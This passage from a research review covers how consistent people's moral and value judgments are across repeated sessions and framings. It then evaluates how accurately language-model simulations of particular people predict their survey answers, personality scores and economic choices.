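So many repetitions also show how the noise varies from person to person. On one contested pair, about a quarter of people always made the same choice, and nearly half made their usual choice 80% to 99% of the time. That second group doesn't fit Converse's model, in which people either have fixed opinions or answer at random. Someone who answered at random 20 times would make their more frequent choice about 59% of the time on average.

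In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a bigger experiment with eight facts per patient, including past violent crimes and number of dependent children. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart. On average, they departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Even 20% is a lot, because a person's usual choice is whichever one they made more often, so someone flipping a coin would depart from it only about 35% of the time over six to ten showings of the same pair.

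### Why close calls are unstable

Both teams estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact. Multiplying the facts by the weights and adding them up gives each patient a score, and the gap between the two scores determines how likely the person is to choose patient A:

Chance of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if A is one point ahead and to 95% if A is three points ahead.

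As this model predicts, people were less consistent when the scores were close. Among the contested pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43. The number of facts to compare doesn't seem to be the reason, since one easy pair differed on all five facts, as the contested pairs did, and still had a stability of 99%. Haste doesn't explain it either, since on one contested pair people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they gave their unusual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave their usual one.

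This is a problem for anyone training a model on such choices. If someone prefers a patient who is better off in every respect, the model learns almost nothing about her priorities. It learns most from the choices she finds nearly even, which she is least likely to repeat.

### Noise or a new rule?

Suppose a woman gives a patient one point for each year of life gained and three for each dependant. Patient A would gain ten years and has no dependants. Patient B would gain five years and has two dependants. A scores 10 points and B scores 11, so she chooses B 73% of the time.

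In the next session she chooses A. She departs from her usual choice 27% of the time, and this may be one of those times. Or she may have decided that dependants matter less and now give them two points each. A would then lead by 10 to 9, and she would choose it 73% of the time from now on. We can't tell which from a single changed answer.

To look for changes in people's rules, both teams fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions for a large set of possible pairs. Keswani and colleagues call disagreement between one person's models "model instability". The averages below are from Boerstler and colleagues' larger study and use random forests, which combine many decision trees.

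| Models compared | Same prediction |
|---|---|
| One person, different sessions | 79.6% |
| Two different people, all their sessions | 73.4% |
| A rule applied with perfect consistency, different sessions | 88.6% |

Even models of a perfectly consistent rule agree only 88.6% of the time, because a few dozen choices aren't enough to determine the rule. Agreement is lower for real people, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that participants changed their rules between sessions. But the artificial rule always gives the same answer, even on close calls. Models of someone with fixed priorities and noisy answers would also agree less than 88.6% of the time, so noise could explain some or all of the difference.

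Surprisingly, people also agreed with themselves only six points more than with strangers. This gap probably understates how distinctive people are, because the models used to compare strangers were trained on up to ten times as many choices as those used to compare people with themselves, and so had less error.

The timing of the disagreements is better evidence of whether people's rules changed. As in panel surveys, gradual change should make distant sessions agree less than neighbouring ones. Keswani and colleagues found this pattern, but the correlation between agreement and the time between sessions was only −0.12, so most people's rules seem to have drifted very little over a week or so.

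The average hides differences between people. Keswani and colleagues divided their participants at the median on both kinds of stability, which produced four groups.

| Repeated answers | Fitted rule | People | How the rule developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started simple and became simpler |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started less simple and became simpler |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many facts throughout |
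| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most facts, with large shifts in their weights |

People with stable answers tended to rely more and more on the one fact that mattered most to them. But when participants who had completed all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them, those with stable answers rated more facts as important than their choices reflected.

Instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's own choices, and its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for people who were stable in both. They also trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on everyone's choices together. The gap was only 5 points for GPT-2, but it did worse than the individual networks for every group.

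Some of the 16 points must be irreducible error. The rest may be learning error, since noisy answers make someone's priorities harder to learn. Old data contributed less. When the researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, its error rate for the least stable group rose over time in three of four tests, but only by a few percentage points.

### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

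People are no more consistent on some of the best-known problems in ethics than on the unfamiliar task of choosing between kidney patients. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again about a week later.

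Between 8% and 20% of people, depending on the dilemma, moved from one side of the scale to the other, with an average of 14%. These people moved by 3.6 points on average, so most of them weren't just making small shifts around the midpoint. Just over half of the participants reversed at least one judgment, but few reversed more than two. Judgments about dilemmas may not be unusually unstable, since Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to general moral questionnaires were about as stable.

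Philosophers would have little to worry about if people had changed their minds for good reasons. To look for signs of this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third session. People who had reversed a judgment between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing it again, whereas a reasoned change should usually last. Those who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness were no more likely to change their judgments. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and this group accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals.

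None of these tests is conclusive. People can forget why they changed their minds, and a few lasting changes could be hidden among many temporary ones. But the results all suggest that reflection caused only a minority of the reversals.

### Constructed preferences

In these studies the question stayed the same, but psychologists have also changed details of the question that shouldn't matter and found that people's answers change too. Many of them conclude that people often have no existing preference and form one when asked.

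Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets like these:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Otherwise | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% chance of $4 | Lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Risky | 33% chance of $16 | Lose $2 | $3.94 |

The students chose which of two bets they would rather play. Later they saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the risky one. But 127 of 173 students put a higher price on the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one. Students rarely chose the risky bet and then put a higher price on the safe one. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough. When people choose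 between two bets, they have no such starting point and focus more on the odds.

Real money reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Fourteen students who played the bets for cash after repeated practice still contradicted themselves in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same pattern among customers of a Las Vegas casino.

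These reversals are systematic. In an interview published by Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose the safe bet over the risky one all three times he was asked to choose, but put a higher price on the risky one all three times he was asked to price them. He said he was satisfied with both his choices and his prices. A retest using either method alone would have shown him to be perfectly consistent, and a model trained on his prices would have predicted his choices wrongly. In six studies with 719 people, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found in *Moral preference reversals* that the way researchers asked could also change which of two acts people judged more moral.

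A number with no connection to the question can also influence the answer. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard. They asked each student whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay for it. The 20% of students with the highest numbers would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for the 20% with the lowest.

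Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. They could clearly rank products within a category, but had hardly any idea what the products were worth to them in dollars. Ariely and colleagues call this combination "coherent arbitrariness". They attribute it to people treating an arbitrary first answer as a precedent and keeping their later answers consistent with it. If they are right, an agent should trust what it has learned about how a user ranks her options more than any figure she has named, such as how much extra she would pay to take a train instead of flying.

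Ariely and colleagues found in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad, even after trying a sample of it.

### Choice blindness

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a magic trick to test people's moral attitudes. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

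Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and uncovered statements with the opposite meaning. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now saw a high rating next to a statement that monitoring should be permitted.

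Participants missed more than half of the reversals, even though they had several chances to say that something had seemed wrong. At least one reversed statement was accepted by 69% of participants, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original answer at least once. People with stronger opinions on an issue noticed more often, but they still missed 31% of the reversals when they had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale.

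These people may have had no real opinion on the issue, or they may have trusted what looked like their own written record more than their memory. Most people can think of an argument for either side of a familiar debate. The experiment is stronger evidence about how people explain their attitudes than about the attitudes themselves, because it shows that someone can give a fluent, sincere reason for a view she didn't hold five minutes earlier.

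Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, found that people who came to believe they had given a different answer from their real one sometimes kept the new attitude afterwards. An AI agent that wrongly records what its user said, and confidently repeats the error to her, could therefore change the opinion it was meant to follow.

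### Discovered preferences

In 1996, the economist Charles Plott argued instead that people have stable preferences but have to discover them. They respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task, and their choices come to reflect what they want only after practice, feedback and real consequences. On this view, many of the laboratory results above are mistakes people made because the task was new to them.

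Some of the evidence supports Plott. When Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the anchoring procedure in 2012, they found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. The keyboard result shouldn't be taken as typical, especially since each fifth of the original sample contained only about 11 students. Preference reversals have held up better. In the 1970s, Plott and David Grether tried to show that these reversals would disappear under proper economic conditions, but they persisted.

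Plott and Ariely and colleagues both predict that people become more consistent with practice, so evidence of this doesn't favor either account. They disagree about whether people who started from different arbitrary numbers will gradually converge, as they should if they are discovering a preference, or stay apart because they are constructing one. Ariely and colleagues tested this by having students repeatedly name the payment they would accept for listening to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Experience with the noise did not reduce the difference. But each student named only nine prices in a single short session, which may not be enough practice to test Plott's idea fairly.

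The moral experiments give mixed support to the idea that people discover their values. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, the correlation between successive sessions rose from 0.66 to 0.74, as we would expect if people were working out what they thought. But it may also have risen because people remembered their earlier answers or because the least consistent people dropped out. In the kidney experiment, about half of the participants moved towards simpler rules, while the rest showed little sign of settling.

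Plott's account may suit tastes better than moral values. Someone who buys the wrong keyboard finds out by using it, but a person choosing between two imaginary patients sees no outcome that could show she was wrong. Even a real choice might not teach her much, because she would never see what would have happened if she had chosen the other patient.

### Which answer should count?

If a person's moral choices change, an AI system could follow the earlier ones, the later ones, some average, or none of them. Keswani and colleagues argue that the right option depends on why the choices changed. The people who came to rely on a single fact may have learned through practice what mattered most to them, in which case the system should follow their later choices. But they may instead have grown tired of weighing eight facts 60 times per session, and then their earlier choices better reflect what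 they think when they are paying attention.

Engineers can give recent choices more weight if a person's values have changed, or treat departures from her usual pattern as noise if they haven't. With the wrong method, the system would either keep applying a view she has given up or treat choices she made because she was tired as evidence of her values. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show whether someone's values have changed, and they recommend also asking people for their reasons. Reasons should help, but the choice blindness experiments show that people can make up a convincing explanation afterwards.

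The timing of the changes could also help show whether fatigue caused them. If it did, people should use simpler rules towards the end of each session and return to more complex ones at the start of the next. A rule that someone has learned should remain after a rest. But a rule that remains didn't necessarily come from reflection, because an arbitrary first answer can also become a lasting habit.

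A system could also show the user an accurate record of her conflicting answers and ask which one she stands by. She may say that she has no preference. If the choice is between two similar hotels, the agent can book either. But as Boerstler and colleagues point out, two patients who need the same kidney care who gets it, even if the person choosing does not. A system that treated her latest pick as a considered judgment would be giving one patient priority based on an arbitrary choice.

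## AI simulations of particular people, checked against those people

Researchers can give a language model a written account of a person and tell it to answer new questions as she would, instead of fitting a model to her choices. The account may be a few demographic facts, hundreds of survey answers or the transcript of a long interview. Companies already sell such simulations, often called digital twins, to market researchers. Several teams have now asked simulations and the people they imitate the same questions.

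### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans

Park and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests. In 2024 an AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, first about their life story and then about subjects such as race and experiences of arrest. It followed a script that other researchers had written and added about 80 follow-up questions per person. The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

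The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model from 2026, answer the survey as each person, with different amounts of information about that person. They never gave it the answer it was supposed to predict. They also dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, which left 150.

For comparison, they trained decision trees and an open-weight language model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' answers to these questions and tested both on other participants.

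| Method | Answers matched | Divided by retest figure | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% | – |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Claude, paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Claude, demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Claude, survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Claude, interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Decision trees, demographics and survey answers | 72.6% | 91% | 66% |
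| Claude, interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Trained Qwen, interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| People's own retest | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Dividing by the retest figure makes weak predictors look good. Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% on that measure, although the rule can't tell any two people apart. The last column starts from that rule instead:

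Share of gap closed = (accuracy − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3)

For the best-informed Claude simulations, this is 13.5 ÷ 20.2, or 67%. Demographics alone close only 5% of the gap.

Even these shares may be too high, because retest agreement isn't a strict ceiling. If the true ceiling is 89.2%, the highest value consistent with the retest data, the best Claude simulations closed 45% of the gap and the trained Qwen model closed 53%. But the most common answer is a slightly unfair baseline for Claude, since finding it requires the participants' own data. On the 132 questions in both surveys, the most common answers in the 2022 national survey matched only 56.3% of participants' answers.

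### Where the accuracy came from

Interviews and survey answers were equally useful to Claude overall. The interviews helped more with questions about people's background, work and religion, while the survey answers helped more with questions about their attitudes.

The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and clues to the answer for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being in school probably has no supervisor at work. Some of the accuracy therefore came from knowing people's circumstances rather than their values. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a longer interview of the same kind would probably add little.

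Claude made some mistakes that a better model would have avoided. With the survey answers, Claude scored 69.3%, while decision trees with roughly the same personal information scored 72.6%. The trees had learned from other participants how answers to these questions go together. Claude matched the trees only when it also had the interviews, which decision trees can't process.

Qwen scored 69.0% when given a person's interview and survey answers, and 75.2% when it was also trained on other participants. When the researchers trained it with only demographic information, it scored 62.2%. Training on other people's answers was much more useful when the model also had detailed information about the person.

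Park and colleagues also calculated correlations for questions with ordered answers, such as levels of agreement. The best-informed Claude simulations correlated with people's answers at 0.64. Correcting for inconsistency in both the people and the simulations raised this to 0.74. Squaring 0.74 gives 0.55, so the simulations captured a little over half of the lasting differences between people on these questions. People changing their answers doesn't explain the rest, because the correction already accounts for that.

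Three of the authors co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of this kind, and a fourth owns shares in it. The team designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company was founded, and made the revisions afterward.

### Personality traits and economic games

When Claude predicted people's scores on five personality traits from demographics alone, its average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone. Its predictions still correlated with people's scores at 0.73.

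Both figures can be right because the researchers calculated the correlation across the five traits within each person. Most people describe themselves as more agreeable than neurotic (the average scores in *Twin-2K-500* were 4.0 and 2.7), so a simulation that gives everybody this typical profile will correlate well with most people. The interviews and survey answers did add information about individuals. They cut the average error to 0.47, which closed about half of the gap to people's own retest error of 0.30.

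In the economic games, the extra information didn't help. The games test traits such as generosity and trust, for example by asking someone how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger. The researchers put all choices on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Prediction of choices in the games | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
| Sample average for everyone | 0.28 |
| Claude, demographics | 0.27 |
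| Claude, interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| Trained Qwen, interview and survey answers | 0.24 |
| People's own retest | 0.21 |

The trained model did best, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer. This can beat guessing the sample average for everyone, because the single guess with the smallest average absolute error is the median.

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act when money is at stake. Claude's choices were also closer to the selfish, profit-maximizing option than people's were, and giving it more information about those people didn't correct this. An agent that handles a person's money may therefore not be able to learn from her description of herself how to be as generous as she is.

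### Variance compression and other distortions

Simulated people tend to differ less from one another than real people do, which researchers call variance compression. Park and colleagues measured this and several related distortions.

| Measure | Real people | Claude, demographics | Claude, interview and survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
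| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 1 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

Richer information roughly halved most of the distortions but removed none. The simulated people were still too consistent in their politics, so someone with mostly left-wing views was simulated as having left-wing views on nearly everything. A simulation with this fault would tend to miss that a man who supports every other environmental policy opposes the wind farm near his village.

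Variance compression is a fault in a simulated population, but some of it is desirable when predicting an individual. Suppose predictions have the right average, correlate with people's answers at r, and have a standard deviation s times as large as people's. Then

R² = 2rs − s²

This is highest when s equals r, so predictions that correlate with answers at 0.64 should be 64% as spread out as the answers. A pollster estimating how many people hold extreme views needs the full spread, but someone predicting what one user wants usually doesn't.

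### Answering as a type

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, tested simulations based on much less information. They took 500 respondents from each of 28 countries in the European Social Survey and described each of the 14,000 people with 31 facts: their country, nine facts about their circumstances, such as age, education and health, and their answers to a 21-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, two of the cheaper models from Google and OpenAI, then played each person and answered 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, religion and climate change.

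The models' answers correlated with the real person's at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. A linear regression using the same 31 facts reached 0.44. The regression was also fitted to about 11,000 other respondents' answers to each question, while the language models had only their general knowledge beyond those facts. The comparison shows that the models made poor use of the facts, although a regression can't be fitted to a new question that nobody has answered.

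The 31 facts explained 19% of the variation in people's real answers, but 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès conclude that the models answer as a type of person and leave out how real individuals differ from that type. Rerunning GPT-5-mini didn't restore these differences. Its answers varied between runs, but this variation was only 12% as large as the variation the facts left unexplained among real people.

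A predictor that has only these 31 facts about a person should give the average answer of everyone who shares them. The regression approximates that average, and the models did worse than the regression because they were partly wrong about these averages. Gemini's answers correlated with the regression's estimates at only 0.59, and those estimates correlated with people's real answers at 0.44. If the models could predict a person's answers only by estimating this average, we would expect Gemini's answers to correlate with people's real answers at about 0.59 × 0.44, or 0.26. The actual correlation was 0.28.

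The models mostly went wrong by relying too heavily on whichever value was closest in meaning to the question. One question asked how personally responsible people felt for reducing climate change. Concern for nature accounted for 62% of what the facts could predict in GPT-5-mini's answers, but only 25% in people's. The best predictor of people's answers was their country, which had little effect on the model's. Schwartz's values do predict attitudes, but less strongly than the models' answers imply.

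The models were also overconfident in these guesses. The variance of Gemini's answers was 87% of the variance of people's answers, so s is about 0.93. With a correlation of 0.28, the formula gives an R-squared of about −0.35, even after removing Gemini's tendency to answer too high or too low on average. GPT-5-mini's R-squared is about −0.2. These figures are rough because they combine averages over 15 questions, but on this measure both models did worse than giving everyone the average answer. The regression had an R-squared of 0.19. Moving Gemini's answers 70% of the way towards the average would raise its R-squared to about 0.08, so overconfidence explains much, but not all, of its shortfall against the regression.

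Suchecki and Florès compare the models to the simple, consistent rules that Dawes studied, although here an actual linear rule did considerably better.

When the researchers hid the three facts that GPT-5-mini had relied on most for each question, it used a few of the remaining facts instead. Its answers became less varied and did not indicate that important information was missing. An agent that has lost access to its user's messages might likewise sound as sure as before.

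### How 72% accuracy fits with a correlation of 0.2

*Twin-2K-500* is a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered about 500 questions, including personality tests, intelligence tests and economic choices. Given most of a person's answers, GPT-4.1-mini predicted their responses on 17 tasks it hadn't seen, mostly classic experiments on biases in judgment, with 71.7% accuracy. Random guessing was 59.2% accurate. When people repeated the tasks, their answers matched their earlier ones with 81.7% accuracy, so the model was 88% as accurate as the people themselves.

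Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies and compared their answers with those of GPT-4.1 simulations of them. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a certain article or how they felt about algorithms that screen job applicants.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
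|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

(The correlation in the second row isn't zero because people in some studies saw different versions of a question.)

Information about these people raised the model's accuracy only slightly, from 73.4% to 74.8%. Sensible guesses score well even without that information, because both projects give partial credit for near misses and most people's answers aren't far from the middle or from one another. On a seven-point scale, for example, answering 5 when the person answered 4 scores 83%. *Twin-2K-500* compares its simulations with random guessing, which is much easier to beat than a model that has no personal information.

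A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation between people. Even perfectly calibrated predictions with that correlation would have a typical error just 2% smaller than guessing the average. Predictions can therefore have an accuracy above 70% and a correlation near 0.2.

Peng and colleagues compared simulations given a person's full set of answers with simulations given only demographics. On one outcome, how much people felt a lack of control, the full set of answers made the simulations much better at ranking people but hardly any better at giving their exact answers. The correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 89.2% to 90.7%.

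Zhang and Ma (2026) repeated the 17 tasks with other models in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* and found the same pattern. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, but most correlations across people were below 0.30. Correlations within each person, which Park's team used for personality, were much higher. The same simulated answers can therefore be reported as a success or a failure, depending on the measure.

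The low correlations in the 19 studies are also averages over very different topics. The simulations did worse than usual on political questions and on questions where one answer was clearly more respectable. Many questions about values are of one or both kinds. One reason for the errors may be that people sometimes admit to views that a model trained to be agreeable seldom expresses. In *Twin-2K-500*, about 45% of people refused a hypothetical vaccine that could kill them but was less dangerous than the disease, compared with only 4% of the simulations.

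### Panels and social media posts

Other tests from 2026 used information that researchers or companies might already have, rather than data collected in order to build simulations.

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, gave language models Dutch panel members' answers from before 2023 and had the models predict the same people's later answers. In the test on recurring surveys about subjects such as health, politics and personality, the models' information came from separate one-off surveys, so they couldn't copy an earlier answer to the same question.

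GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of people's answers when given no information about them and 50.7% when given background facts such as age and income. The best result was 53.6%, from Gemini 3 Flash when given a summary of the person's earlier answers and the full text of the most relevant ones. Simulations did worst on subjective questions and for people with unusual patterns of answers. An agent is most useful to such people if it can learn how they differ from everyone else.

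Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, had more success with a German panel, using models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Given 38 basic facts about each person, one model, Qwen 3, produced answers that correlated with people's at 0.30. Adding 728 survey answers raised the correlation to 0.59. Choosing the answers that varied most between people worked no better than choosing at random, so the gain seems to have come mainly from the number of answers.

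But the German questions were mostly about facts such as jobs, housing, migration and income. Only about 4% of those the models had to predict concerned attitudes, values or personality. Facts about a household limit one another in a way that opinions often don't. For example, someone who reports her working hours also reveals that she has a job, but her view on immigration leaves her view on climate change fairly open.

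A personal agent is more likely to have its user's messages and posts than hundreds of the user's survey answers. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. The models' answers weren't consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and adding more text didn't reliably help. For people with very high or low scores on a trait, the models often stayed near the middle of the scale.

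That test used models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so the result may not hold for current ones. Di Cursi and colleagues note that earlier research did find information about personality in people's writing, but the cues are subtle and depend heavily on context.

### Better models or better information?

The correlations across people in these studies range from 0.2 to more than 0.6.

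| Study | Model | Information about each person | What the model predicted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | Long interview and survey answers | Attitudes and facts in an established survey | 0.64 |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | Qwen 3 | 766 survey answers | Mostly facts about people's lives | 0.59 |
| Suchecki and Florès | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 facts, including 21 about values | Social and political attitudes | 0.28 |
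| Peng and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | About 500 survey answers | Reactions in 19 new studies | 0.20 |

The 0.64 figure is slightly inflated because it estimates the correlation between underlying attitudes, which is usually higher than an ordinary correlation between answers on a short scale. But the gap between 0.64 and 0.20 is too large for this to explain most of it.

Newer models do not seem to simulate particular people much more accurately. Peng and colleagues replaced their model with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, but the highest correlation was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down. In the Dutch panel, the best and worst of the three models differed by only about three percentage points when given the same information. Longer reasoning did not change Claude's accuracy in the trials that Park's team used to choose its settings.

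Changing the information had much larger effects, raising Claude's accuracy from 60.4% to 72.8% and doubling the correlation in the German panel. Relevance seems to matter as well as quantity. When Zhang and Ma predicted people's responses to a personality questionnaire, using only the answers most closely related to personality worked nearly as well as using everything they had about each person. The participants in the 19 new studies had answered hundreds of questions, but few had much to do with sharing articles or screening job applicants.

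Models may still be able to extract more from the information, because several models can score about the same when they share a weakness. The regression in the European survey and the trained version of Qwen both did better than untrained language models given the same facts about each person, because they had learned how other people answered the same questions. Training on other people's answers to different questions may not help. When Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the original dataset and tested it on the new studies, it did no better overall than the untrained model.

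The 75.2% that Qwen reached after training may not be close to the highest accuracy possible from the interviews and survey answers. It is 4 to 14 percentage points below the ceiling set by people's own inconsistency, and nobody knows how much of that gap comes from missing information. Qwen learned from only about 840 people at a time, whereas in the Dutch contest to predict births, accuracy kept improving until the models had learned from about 100,000.

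## Predicting new value judgments from a person's earlier ones

Some researchers give a model only a person's value judgments and test it on other judgments by the same person. This makes it easier to see how much each additional judgment improves the predictions. An AI agent has a similar task when it has seen its user approve some things and refuse others, and must predict the user's response to something new.

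### Hundreds of statements, modest gains

Jiang and colleagues tested language models on IndieValueCatalog, their dataset of World Values Survey statements. Given some of a person's statements, the models, which dated from 2024 and included GPT-4o, predicted 55% to 65% of the others correctly. Giving GPT-4o 200 statements raised its accuracy by about 9 percentage points. Demographic facts could not replace the statements. Training models on the dataset improved their predictions, much as training on other participants' data helped Qwen in Park and colleagues' study.

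Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCBO*, tested newer models on the same survey. For each question, the models saw the person's demographics and the one to three earlier answers closest in meaning to it. The last column below shows the results when the models answered a group of related questions together, so they could use the earlier answers chosen for the whole group.

| Model | One earlier answer | Three earlier answers | Three per question, shared across a group |
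|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.9% | 54.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.6% | 52.6% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.5% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 50.9% | 51.5% | 55.4% |

Two more answers raised scores by 0.6 to 2.8 points. On an American survey, the two DeepSeek models gained about 6 points from the same change, so the benefit depends on the questions. The newer models did only slightly better than GPT-4.1, which came out in 2025. These scores look lower than those of Jiang and colleagues partly because the models had to pick the exact answer, not just the broad position. Li and colleagues compare the models with one another but not with the most common answer, so the scores don't show how much skill the models had.

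### Answers on the same subject

In *ExpertIVS*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could predict a person's views on one subject from their views on others. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a profile of each of 480 World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries, with one section for demographics and one for each of 13 subjects, such as religion, migration and corruption. The same model then answered the survey as each person. The scoring was lenient, counting a prediction as correct if it fell in the same part of the scale as the real answer.

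| What the model saw | Score |
|---|---|
| Profile, including the subject of the question | 90.8% |
| Profile without that subject | 57.4% |
| Profile without that subject or demographics | 54.8% |
| Separate statements in the style of IndieValueCatalog, without that subject | 52.1% |

The first row mostly measures whether the model could repeat answers that the profile already summarized. The score fell by 33 points when the model had to infer a person's views on a subject from the other 12. Adding demographics made almost no difference when the profile covered the subject, but raised the score by 2.6 points when it didn't.

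Predictions were best for security (71%) and much worse for economic values (46%). Wang and colleagues found that scores were lower on topics where people's answers varied more. Always guessing the most common answer would also score lower on those topics, so a high score may reflect agreement among respondents rather than insight into any one of them.

Answers to closely related questions are also the most useful for predicting a poll's overall results. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) gave language models the real results of other questions from the same survey. Its measure of a simulation's worth rose to 38.5 with three such results, 45.3 with ten, and 50.5 with half the survey, about 29 questions. The gains were largest when the model saw a result from the same set of related questions as the question it had to predict.

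### Value profiles

A long list of past answers is hard for a user to check. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing it with a value profile, a short written description of what a person seems to care about. One language model writes the profile from some of the person's judgments, and another uses it to predict the person's other judgments.

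To measure how much information a profile contains, Sorensen and colleagues trained one model with the profiles and one without them, then tested both on people neither had seen. They scored each prediction by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's real answer:

Usable information = average loss without the profile − average loss with it

Suppose a model without the profile gives the real answer a probability of 0.5, which is a loss of 1 bit. If the profile raises the probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.74 bits, so the profile contains 0.26 bits of usable information about that answer. Overconfidence can make the model do worse with the profile than without it. If the profile raises the probability of the real answer to 0.8 on one question but lowers it to 0.2 on another, the average loss rises from 1 bit to 1.32 bits.

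Sorensen and colleagues compared profiles with demographics and with the original judgments on which the profiles were based. They focused on four large datasets, which covered American political opinions, hateful comments, offensive chatbot conversations and moral judgments. In the moral judgment dataset, each "person" was actually a single value, right or duty paired with judgments of many situations, so it provides little evidence of how well profiles describe real people.

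Raw examples contained the most usable information in all four. The best profiles, written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, kept more than 70% of that information. A profile can't contain more information than the examples it summarizes, and it loses details. For example, "Supports environmental protection" leaves out that a man has always opposed a wind farm.

Profiles contained more predictive information than demographics did, except on political opinions, where the demographics included party affiliation. On the other datasets, demographics added little. Two people of the same age, sex and education can disagree about almost anything, whereas a profile is based on judgments the person has already made.

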